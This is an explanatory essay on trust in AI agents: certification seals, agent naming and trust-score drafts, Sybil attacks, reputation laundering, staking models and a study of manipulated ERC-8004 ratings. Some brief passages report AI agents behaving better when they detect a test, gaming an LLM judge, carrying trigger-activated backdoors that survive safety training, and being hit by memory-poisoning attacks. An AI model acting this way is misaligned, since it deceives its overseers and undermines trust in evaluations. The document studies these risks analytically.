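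Edelman compared lists of certified sites with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a new email address in each sign-up form, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on the company's advisory board.

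| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites certified by TRUSTe still did worse than uncertified sites when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. They also did worse when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which could fail more of the tests.

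A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this and saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the odds that the site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*. Dubious sites had a strong reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to demand a change from a member.

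TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, the sites that passed could still have been worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, whereas TRUSTe's rules were about privacy and allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, in which case it misled them even if TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

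BBBOnLine evaluated applicants more thoroughly, and Edelman credits it with a modest positive value. The evidence is weak, because the good result depends on only three untrustworthy sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant. Its evaluations were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

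The bank from the $40,000 example could test a certificate for agents in the same way, by comparing how often payments from certified and uncertified agents turn out badly.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's had a similar conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages, including subprime loans like those that Rajan and colleagues studied, and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' repayments. The bank that created a security chose and paid the agencies that rated it. A strict agency risked losing the next deal to a more lenient rival, and the investors who would bear the losses weren't its customers.

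The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated this highly that year.

The fees can't be the whole explanation, because agencies had charged the issuers of ordinary bonds since the 1970s without a failure on this scale. The agencies also had little experience with the new securities, and their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But the fees did give the agencies an incentive to be lenient, and an examiner would have the same incentive if the software company paid it to certify the purchasing agent. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and requiring them to publish complaints, though he notes that attempts to hold rating agencies liable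 have had mixed results.

### Names and version numbers for agents

Developers are now adapting these ideas to agents. Courtney and colleagues propose a naming system based on web certificates. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a tool for testing whether agents stay within their declared abilities. Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) proposes a signed trust score modelled on credit ratings. The naming system and the score both appear in Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that it hasn't endorsed.

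| | Agent Name Service | AgentTrust | Signed trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the examination | Control of a domain name | Answers and tool use in response to test requests | Evidence that the issuer selects |
| Time | Registration, renewal and each declared update | Whenever someone runs the test | Repeatedly, every few minutes for agents that make payments |
| Examiner | A registration authority | Anyone with the open-source software | The issuer of the score |
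| Who pays | Undecided | Unspecified | Left to the issuers |
| Effect of an update | New certificate needed, but the old one can stay valid | No stated effect | No automatic effect |

Under the Agent Name Service (ANS), an operator registers its agent under a domain name and a version number, such as version 1.5.0 at support.example.com. A registration authority checks whether the operator controls the name, issues a certificate for that version and records the registration in a Merkle-tree log. Every change to the software requires a new version number and a new certificate, so a relying party can see which version the operator declared, and when. Courtney and colleagues state that the authority doesn't judge whether an agent behaves well, and leave that judgment to auditors and reputation services.

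The fraudster from the $50,000 example could register an agent too, because the minimum requirement is still control of a domain name. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority also validated the applicant's legal identity. The new version makes proof of legal identity optional, so a cautious relying party would have to require it.

The system also depends on operators to declare their updates. An operator that replaces the model but keeps the old version number still has a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues list checks on the running software, such as hardware attestation, as future work.

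Promoters of ANS have claimed more than this. When it announced that it would launch ANS as an open standard, the Linux Foundation (2026) said that users could verify that an agent's code remains unchanged. Sine (2026), an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, wrote in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that any business could check whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The draft supports only the weaker claim that a business can check which version the operator registered.

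Sine imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS is supposed to detect when a domain name changes owner, but it might well miss the sale if the supplier bought the whole company that owned the name. It also wouldn't reveal new instructions that nobody declared.

It is also unclear what happens to the old version's certificate after an update. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes automatic revocation after a grace period of 24 to 72 hours. The draft has no such deadline, so a faulty version's certificate can stay valid until it expires or the operator revokes it.

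### Testing whether an agent keeps to its declared task

According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), knowing an agent's identity isn't enough to predict its conduct, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Red Hat's AgentTrust tests behaviour directly, using an agent's published description of its skills to generate three kinds of request. A weather agent, for example, might have to report the current weather in Paris, decline to schedule a meeting, and recognise that a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston is outside its task even though it is about weather.

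A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to records of the agent's tool use, AgentTrust also checks what the agent did. It halves the score for an answer if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, and reduces the agent's entire score to zero if the agent used even one undeclared tool. This can expose an agent that uses an undeclared tool and then refuses the request, which a tester who saw only the text would miss.

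Such a test could show whether the purchasing agent refuses to pay an unapproved invoice. That would be more relevant to the $40,000 request than control of a domain name, but Red Hat gives no figures on how often AgentTrust's verdicts are right. It acknowledges that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses, and that an agent could learn to write answers that the judge rates highly. An agent may also behave better than usual when it detects a test. So far, the tool tests only single exchanges, whereas paying an invoice may take several steps.

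Red Hat doesn't say how long a result remains valid. The sensible rule is to suspend the result after a change until someone repeats the test, as Hsu and colleagues require for their reliability profiles.

### A trust score with a signature

In Hood's proposal, an issuer signs a score between 0 and 1 together with the time it computed the score, so nobody else can put a newer date on an old score. Hood compares the issuers to credit bureaus and invites existing bureaus to take part.

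The comparison with credit scores is weak on the most important point, because lenders can check credit scores against actual defaults, but Hood doesn't define an event that the trust score predicts. The draft describes 0 as no trust, 0.5 as neutral and 1 as maximum trust. It leaves the formula to each issuer as a trade secret, though it recommends publishing a description of the method. If two issuers gave the purchasing agent 0.6 and 0.9, the bank couldn't tell which score was more accurate.

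The Hood draft recommends accepting a score up to 24 hours old when an agent only wants to read data, but no more than 30 seconds old when it makes a purchase. Yet it allows issuers to wait up to five minutes between updates for agents that make payments. An issuer that waited the full five minutes would have a score fresh enough for purchases only a tenth of the time. Even a score calculated ten seconds ago may rest on old evidence, such as payments from last month.

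Before using a score, a relying party must check the signature, range and age, and confirm that it recognises the issuer. It doesn't have to check whether the agent's model or instructions have changed, so a score earned under the old configuration can pass to the new one with a fresh timestamp.

An intruder who took over an issuer could sign any score for any of its agents, much as the intruder at DigiNotar could issue fake certificates for Google. Hood suggests using scores from several independent issuers and recording them in public logs. Logs would help less with scores than with web certificates, because Google can recognise a certificate it never requested, but an outsider who finds a score of 0.9 in a log can't tell whether it should have been 0.4.

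## Does reputation work on an agent that can be copied, altered or replaced?

The postcard dealer in the eBay experiment sold under seven extra names for research, but a dishonest seller can use new names to escape a bad record. An operator can rename an agent in seconds, run a thousand copies of it at once, or replace the model behind a name that already has a good record.

### What free new names cost

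An *identity reset* means abandoning a damaged identity and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation can survive when players can reset freely. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see each name's complete history but not who is using it. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them.

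When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by following the rule of cheating anyone who broke it in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. The rule no longer deters cheating if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

The remedy is to treat newcomers badly enough that starting again is unattractive. They have to cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to cancel out the extra payoff of 1 from cheating. An average career of ten rounds is then worth about 9.5 instead of 10. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable convention does much better if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes,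 players could avoid this loss by threatening to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, but in practice a single mistake would then destroy the market.

This result proves that cooperation survives when new names are free, but that honest newcomers are put at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues, who doubt that reputation can work on AI agents at all, cite it as proof of the stronger claim that cooperation collapses. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online forum for swapping playing cards, where a newcomer had to send a card first and hope that the established trader would send one back. The postcard dealer arguably faced the same kind of disadvantage when he got lower prices under his new names.

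An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to make a $40,000 theft unattractive would exclude most small operators, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer a third solution, in which an intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person in each market. A cryptographic technique keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The scheme restores almost full cooperation, but the intermediary must be able to tell people apart. For agents, it would have to certify one pseudonym per operator, since a limit of one per program would do little when anyone can copy the program.

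Some of the model's assumptions favour reputation. Each player has only one name at a time, nobody can falsify the history, and cheating brings the same small gain no matter how much others trust the cheater.

### One operator with many names

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to distort a rating or a vote. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asks whether a computer on a network can tell that two unknown identities belong to separate computers if no authority vouches for them and it can only exchange messages with them. The only direct test is to demand something that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving a separate puzzle for each identity within a time limit.

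Such tests work badly. A machine with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests don't all take place at the same time, it can pass as any number by solving one puzzle after another. If a newcomer needs only ten accepted participants to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can add as many more as it likes. Under the same rule, even a weak machine can obtain 100 identities if 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times.

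Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority, explicit or implicit, can solve the problem in a large network. A manufacturer that builds a unique key into each device can serve as one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must give each participant exactly one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check. A bank that checked the manufacturer's identity when it opened the account has already done something like this, but a domain registrar hasn't, because it will sell the same customer any number of names.

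Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied formulas that compute reputation scores from a snapshot of who has rated whom. They proved that no *symmetric* formula can make false identities harmless, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores whose ratings they are.

An attacker can register as many false identities as there are participants and have them rate each other exactly as the real participants do. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of ratings, so the copy of the top-rated participant gets the same score as the original.

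The proof doesn't apply to formulas that calculate trust starting from particular participants. EigenTrust starts from the network's founders, so a ring of false identities gets no trust unless a trusted user rates one of its members. A bank could start from its own past dealings.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out a gap in this protection. One method treats ratings as pipes and calculates how much trust can flow through them from the bank to each identity. Suppose the bank has had $10,000 of good dealings with an attacker, who then vouches for 100 false identities at $10,000 each. None of them can score higher than the attacker, so the method meets Cheng and Friedman's definitions. But if the bank gives each identity credit in line with its score, the attacker has turned $10,000 of trust into $1 million of credit. Stannat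 and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which an attacker's total gain must stay in proportion to its real contributions, and propose conditions a formula must meet to achieve this.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. An honest user's losses grow more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction falls towards zero. But because the limit applies to each malicious user, it protects honest users much less if one operator can register as a thousand users.

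### What language-model agents lack

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation would fail on language-model agents even if each had a single, permanent name. They describe reputation as a feedback loop in which people observe and rate conduct, the ratings determine who gets future work, and the prospect of losing work keeps everyone honest. They list eight preconditions for this loop and four features of agents that undermine them: interchangeable parts, a persona that anyone can switch with a prompt, memory that an operator can detach, and easy copying.

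| Precondition | Meaning | Features that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same over time | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new identity is expensive | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Switchable persona, interchangeable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties meet again | Switchable persona, interchangeable parts |
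| Observability | Other people can find out what happened | Switchable persona, interchangeable parts |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

Some of the preconditions can be stated precisely. For observability, Hu and colleagues cite Nowak and Sigmund's result that people will go on helping strangers only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, that chance must be greater than one in five.

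Most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on one of three model families, so agents with separate reputations often share a model and differ only in the rest of their configuration. In one experiment, assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times as fast. An attack that plants false memories in agents succeeded 98.2% of the time.

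The argument is strongest on deterrence. A model's weights don't change while it works, so a punishment leaves no trace except in notes that the operator can delete. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent in its instructions that it has been to jail. The agent may well express regret and promise to do better, but it retains nothing of this once the instructions are removed.

Hu and colleagues also seem to go too far in concluding that an agent's score is systematically misleading as a prediction. A model with fixed weights won't grow careless or greedy between one payment and the next, so its record remains a fair guide to similar cases as long as the rest of the configuration stays the same. They mention a reputation system for simulated agents that worked because identities and configurations stayed fixed. The important exception is an agent that behaves well only until a particular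 moment. They cite models that researchers trained to switch to bad behaviour at a trigger, and later safety training failed to remove that behaviour.

### Three ways to launder a reputation

If the operator can change the agent behind a name, a good score earned under that name may not describe the agent now using it. Hu and colleagues identify three ways this can happen.

An operator can swap the model in an agent's configuration, and the new model inherits the old one's record. This can happen without bad intent, since providers routinely update their models. Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, the history belongs to a blockchain address, whatever software now uses that address.

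After a theft, an operator can also start again under a new name, but may not need to if the agent has a long record. Under the basic Beta formula, an agent with 10,000 good outcomes and one theft of $40,000 still scores 99.98%. A reset is most useful to an agent with a short record or a very bad one.

Finally, someone can *copy a trusted agent*, for example by sending it enough requests to train an imitation, and then run an altered version. As Hu and colleagues describe it, this is the weakest of the three methods, because the copy has no ratings under its new name. It benefits only if relying parties trust it because it resembles the original. The more serious danger is that an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under one name, all with the same score, and send a thousand requests for $40,000 before the first complaint arrives.

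Agents can also build up a record quickly. At one payment per second, an agent could make 10,000 payments in less than three hours, and an operator that controlled the accounts at both ends would get the money back.

To prevent operators from swapping configurations unnoticed, Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. This would penalize honest operators who update their agents. If the software company updated the purchasing agent every week, the agent's record would never exceed about 100 payments. By the 3/n rule, the highest expected loss on the $40,000 payment would then be $1,200 instead of $12.

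The problem is worse if memory counts as part of the configuration, because each payment changes the agent's memory and so the record never covers more than one payment. Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem.

### Companies, operators and better models

Companies have no bodies either, yet their reputations work. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately affects people: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is a good answer, but it implies that reputation can also work for an agent whose operator has something to lose. A company can replace its staff, machines and products while keeping its name, much as an agent can change its parts. The company's reputation still works because the people behind the name have something to lose.

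Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's services, because their operators are identifiable. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents and the person blamed has had little control over what happened. They expect it to fail completely for agents with no operator, such as one abandoned by its creator that earns enough to keep itself running. They say the web is moving in this direction, and cite blockchain agents that control their own digital wallets.

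Such agents exist, but they may not become common in ordinary commerce, and a bank can refuse requests from an agent with no accountable operator. The law could also require such agents to have an owner. Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and people would own. Hu and colleagues object that this makes the owner accountable and not the agent, but an accountable owner would probably be enough for a bank that wants its $40,000 back.

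Another objection is that models are becoming safer and more stable. Hu and colleagues answer that this progress addresses only the switchable persona, since an operator can still replace the model, wipe its memory or copy it. They expect that models that learn continually will remember more but also change more. They also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, a prompt exists that triggers it.

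These replies describe possibilities, and the bank needs to know how often they occur. If each new model pays invoices at least as reliably as the last one, the old record is still useful and, if anything, understates the new model's reliability. The bank can't know this in advance, but it can look at how well the software company has chosen and tested new models in the past.

### Rating the operator instead

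Suppose the bank rates the software company instead of its agent. The company persists over time, keeps records and loses business when its agents misbehave, so it meets most of the eight preconditions. Swapping the model no longer clears a bad record, because the failures of the new model and of every copy also go on the company's record.

The legal analogy behind the paper's title supports this approach. Hu and colleagues compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, in whom distinct personalities share one body, and report that courts have never settled whom to hold responsible. Under one of the competing theories, the body is responsible whichever personality was in control, and the closest thing an agent has to a body is its operator.

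Rating operators has weaknesses too. A company with a thousand agents can have a good average record even if one of them is terrible. A fraudster can register a new company, which usually costs more than giving an agent a new name but may cost much less than $40,000, so the bank needs to know who is behind the company. An attacker can also hijack a careful company's agent, although a company whose agents are often hijacked probably deserves a worse rating.

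Hu and colleagues argue convincingly that we shouldn't expect an agent to fear for its own reputation. Their argument doesn't rule out trusting an agent because of its operator's reputation, but that works only if the relying party can identify the operator and the operator has more to lose than it could steal.

### When a good reputation makes theft pay

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. The decision-maker weighs profits over time, so it is most naturally understood as the operator. Reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), which together determine v, the value customers entrust to the agent in each period.

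An honest operator earns a fee on v and can spend money on quality to improve its future ratings. A dishonest operator steals some or all of v once, pays a fixed cost to start again, and continues with a poor reputation. A better reputation makes honesty more profitable, but it also increases how much the operator can steal.

A simplified case shows how the two effects compare. The operator earns a 5% fee, can steal everything that customers entrust to the agent, and has to pay $100 for a reset, after which it earns nothing. Its reputation stays constant as long as it is honest. Its *discount factor* is 0.9, meaning that a dollar earned one period later is worth 90 cents today. The value of staying honest is then

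0.05v × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.05v × 10 = 0.5v

Stealing is worth v − 100. It pays if v − 100 is more than 0.5v, that is, if v is more than $200.

| Value entrusted per period | Value of honesty | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $0 |
| $200 | $100 | $100 |
| $400 | $200 | $300 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $900 |

The $100 reset cost is enough to protect customers while the agent handles small sums, but it doesn't rise as the business grows. An operator whose reputation attracts $1,000 per period has more reason to steal than one whose reputation attracts $100.

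The result depends heavily on the numbers. With a fee of 10%, honesty would be worth v and stealing would never pay. The same is true with a 5% fee and a discount factor of 0.95. Gatta and colleagues derive a general condition for the case in which reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake. Temptation grows with reputation if

share that the operator can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor)

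In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.1, or one half. If the operator could steal less than half of v, a better reputation would give it more reason to be honest. Reputation therefore works best when operators have high fees and a long-term outlook, and when something else, such as a spending cap in the bank's system, limits how much an agent can take.

Deterrence also depends on how a marketplace responds to theft. Gatta and colleagues show that a thief who can keep the old identity, with somewhat worse ratings, generally has more reason to steal than one who must start again from nothing. The agent that still scores 99.98% after a theft is an extreme example of the first case. A marketplace that removed the agent and made its operator start again would deter theft better than one that only added a bad rating.

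These results come from theory and computer calculations, and Gatta and colleagues leave tests on real agent markets to future work. The model assumes that theft always damages the thief's reputation, so it understates the temptation to steal when victims can't tell theft from an honest mistake. It also assumes that the decision-maker wants money, but an agent with other aims might ignore the calculation.

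### What a stake changes

Suppose the operator must lock up a share s of the value v that customers entrust to the agent, and loses this stake if the agent cheats. The value of stealing then falls to (1 − s)v − 100. An honest operator also loses what the locked money could have earned elsewhere. If that is one cent per dollar per period, the value of honesty falls from 0.5v to 0.5v − 0.1sv.

| Stake | Value of honesty | Value of stealing | Stealing pays above | Honest profit lost |
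|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5v | v − 100 | $200 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.47v | 0.7v − 100 | about $435 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.45v | 0.5v − 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.44v | 0.4v − 100 | Never | 12% |

A stake of more than about 56% makes theft of any size unprofitable. That is a good result for a cost of 12% of an honest operator's profit, but the software company would have to lock up $24,000 for the $40,000 payment.

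Deterring theft with stakes quickly becomes more expensive as the cost of capital rises. If each locked dollar costs four cents per period, the stake has to exceed 83% to rule out theft at every size, and honest operators lose about two thirds of their profit. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses. Such assets might still deter theft, but they could be hard to sell when a victim needs compensation.

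Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. Locked capital makes additional business less profitable, so the operator has less reason to improve its service and attract more customers. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. If the cost of the stake used up the whole fee, theft might even become more attractive, because the operator would have no honest profit to lose. They leave that case to future research.

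Someone also has to decide when an operator loses its stake. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds as an alternative to entry fees, but note that bonds need a central authority to judge misconduct, and that many people on the internet distrust such authorities. Verdicts can also be wrong, and a 1% chance per period of losing the stake unfairly costs an honest operator about as much as losing one cent of earnings on each locked dollar. Signed grants and receipts can make verdicts more reliable, at least when the dispute is about whether the principal authorised a payment.

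Splitting the business among false identities doesn't get around a proportional stake, because an operator with forty agents still has to lock up the same share of the total. Stakes are harder to design when one deposit backs several services, as in *restaking*, where the operators of a blockchain take deposits that already secure it and pledge them to other services as well. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider prove that no rule for seizing deposits can prevent both attacks that use several false identities at once and attacks in which the attacker keeps some of its false identities out. Before relying on an operator's stake, a bank should therefore find out whether the same money also backs promises to someone else.

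## What happened when AI agents were given public ratings?

On 29 January 2026, ERC-8004, the standard for agent registries that De Rossi and colleagues had proposed, went live on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public database that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can quietly delete one. ERC-8004 defines three registries:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The owner can sell this identity to someone else, ratings included.
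- The *reputation registry* stores ratings. A rating is a number with up to two labels, or tags, such as "uptime" or "quality", and an optional link to a file with details.
- The *validation registry* is for independent checks of a particular piece of work, for example by running the task again or by hardware attestation. It is the part of the standard designed for per-action evidence.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. The validation registry wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains.

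| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain (BSC) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description, and 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC, shared the same stock description of a trading agent. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description at the end of the period, so it is hard to see what the reviewers were rating.

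Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that people have reason to distort. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no one should be able to move the score at will with a few false ratings, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator could gain. They tested the plain average of an agent's ratings, which the registry's own software can calculate, and it met none of the four conditions.

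### Stars, dollars and milliseconds in one field

The standard lets reviewers enter a quality score, a percentage, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars as the number in a rating. Of the 764 ratings on Base above 100, 730 were revenue figures. An average that mixes these measures is meaningless. For example, a quality score of 90 and revenue of $1,600 average to 845.

A user can restrict the average to one tag, but the tags have no standard meanings. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were probably using a five-star scale and others a 100-point scale.

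Scores for the same agent also differed between blockchains. For 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, Xiong et al. found practically no correlation between the two scores (0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

### Moving an average with one rating

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker adds one rating of x. The new average is (nm + x) / (n + 1). To move it to a target t, the attacker sets this equal to t and solves for x:

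x = (n + 1)t − nm

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. To bring its score down to zero, the attacker needs

x = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000

One such entry cancels more than 1,500 good ratings. The software accepts it because the only requirement is that the number be between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. A single entry can also raise an average, so an agent with ten ratings averaging 20 can reach 95 with one entry of 845.

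The obvious remedy is to cap ratings at 0 and 100. An attacker who wants to raise the average then has to add several ratings of 100. The number needed, rounded up, is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues made this calculation for tags that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Most agents had so few ratings that one or two more made a large difference to their average.

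A cap better protects an agent with a long record. The agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 only after 171 ratings of zero. But at the median fee on Base, these would cost about 46 cents in total.

### Ratings without evidence of a transaction

The software blocks ratings only from the addresses of an agent's owner or authorised operator, so an owner can still rate the agent from a second account. Reviewers can attach evidence of a payment or a completed task, but they don't have to, and the registry doesn't check it. 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BSC had no such evidence.

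Some of these reviewers may have been real customers who attached nothing to their ratings. The researchers therefore looked for payments by reviewers on the Base blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other small sums automatically. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. Even these reviewers may have paid agents other than the ones they rated.

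The other 95% of ratings could still be genuine. A reviewer may have paid in another currency or used a free service, and a program that tests whether agents are online has no reason to pay them. But a reader of one of these ratings can't tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent needed one false rating to reach a score of 90, so these fees were also the median cost of manipulating a score. Among agents on Base whose x402 payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median income from those payments was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a false rating.

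This comparison is rough, because an agent's income isn't the same as an attacker's profit, and most agents had no traceable income. The study also didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score. Still, a fee of a few cents won't deter anyone hoping for a $40,000 payment.

### How the researchers looked for false reviewers

A new account needs some currency before it can pay its first fee, and usually another account supplies it. The researchers traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers as Sybils (false identities) if their chains led back to the same source, and removed every rating those reviewers had given.

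| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left about 82% of rated agents across the three blockchains with no ratings. Among agents that lost only some of their ratings, the median change in score was −11 points on Ethereum and +9 on BSC, so the flagged reviewers hadn't always inflated scores.

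Two accounts with the same funder may have different owners. People often buy currency at an exchange, which sends it to all its customers from a few accounts, so strangers can share a first funder. A platform that opens accounts for its users creates the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't describe excluding exchanges.

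Their own figures give some reason to suspect false alarms. On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. But 669 of the 770 contain a reference that matches a real payment on the blockchain, nearly always through one platform's escrow account. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore cite a real payment. The flags could still be correct if operators paid their own agents or reviewers copied references from other people's payments. It is also possible that the platform had funded the accounts of genuine customers, which would make the flags on their ratings false alarms.

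The method can also miss Sybils, for instance if an attacker funds each account from a different exchange or through a smart contract. On Base, the researchers found by other means that one operator had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never used again.

The evidence is strongest on BSC, where one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, 6,295 of them in a single day. This group wrote about three quarters of all ratings on BSC, and nearly three quarters of its ratings were exactly 70. It may have been an automated service rather than a fraud, but its 20 accounts can hardly be counted as 20 independent opinions. *AgentValve* describes the flagged groups as "candidate coordinated campaigns", which seems appropriately cautious. The exact share of Sybils is uncertain, but the ratings clearly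 came from far fewer people than they appeared to.

### The designers' defence

De Rossi and colleagues never presented the raw average as a finished score. An early draft warned that false identities could inflate an agent's reputation. They saw the standard's contribution as publishing ratings in a common format, and they expected others to build services for choosing which reviewers to trust. The registry's averaging function therefore requires users to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to include.

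Quicknode (2026), which runs a search tool for the registries, already does some of this filtering. It counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have an approved tag and that the reviewer hasn't withdrawn, which excludes the entry of −155,000. In the public discussion of the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant argued against building a compulsory deposit into the standard, saying that a single deposit mechanism wouldn't suit the wide range of uses for agents and that a separate standard could provide one.

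This is a good answer to the complaints about scales and averages, because anyone can discard absurd values and use a better formula. It is a weaker answer to the lack of evidence, because a scoring service can't tell from a bare "100" in the registry whether the reviewer was a customer. It would need information about the reviewer from elsewhere, and the services for rating reviewers didn't exist yet when Xiong and colleagues wrote.

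The designers had also considered stricter rules. The De Rossi draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required customers to have the agent's signed permission to rate it. The version that went live has neither rule. Requiring permission would have stopped strangers from ruining a good agent's score, but an operator could still have given permission to its own fake customers and withheld it from anyone likely to complain.

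### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
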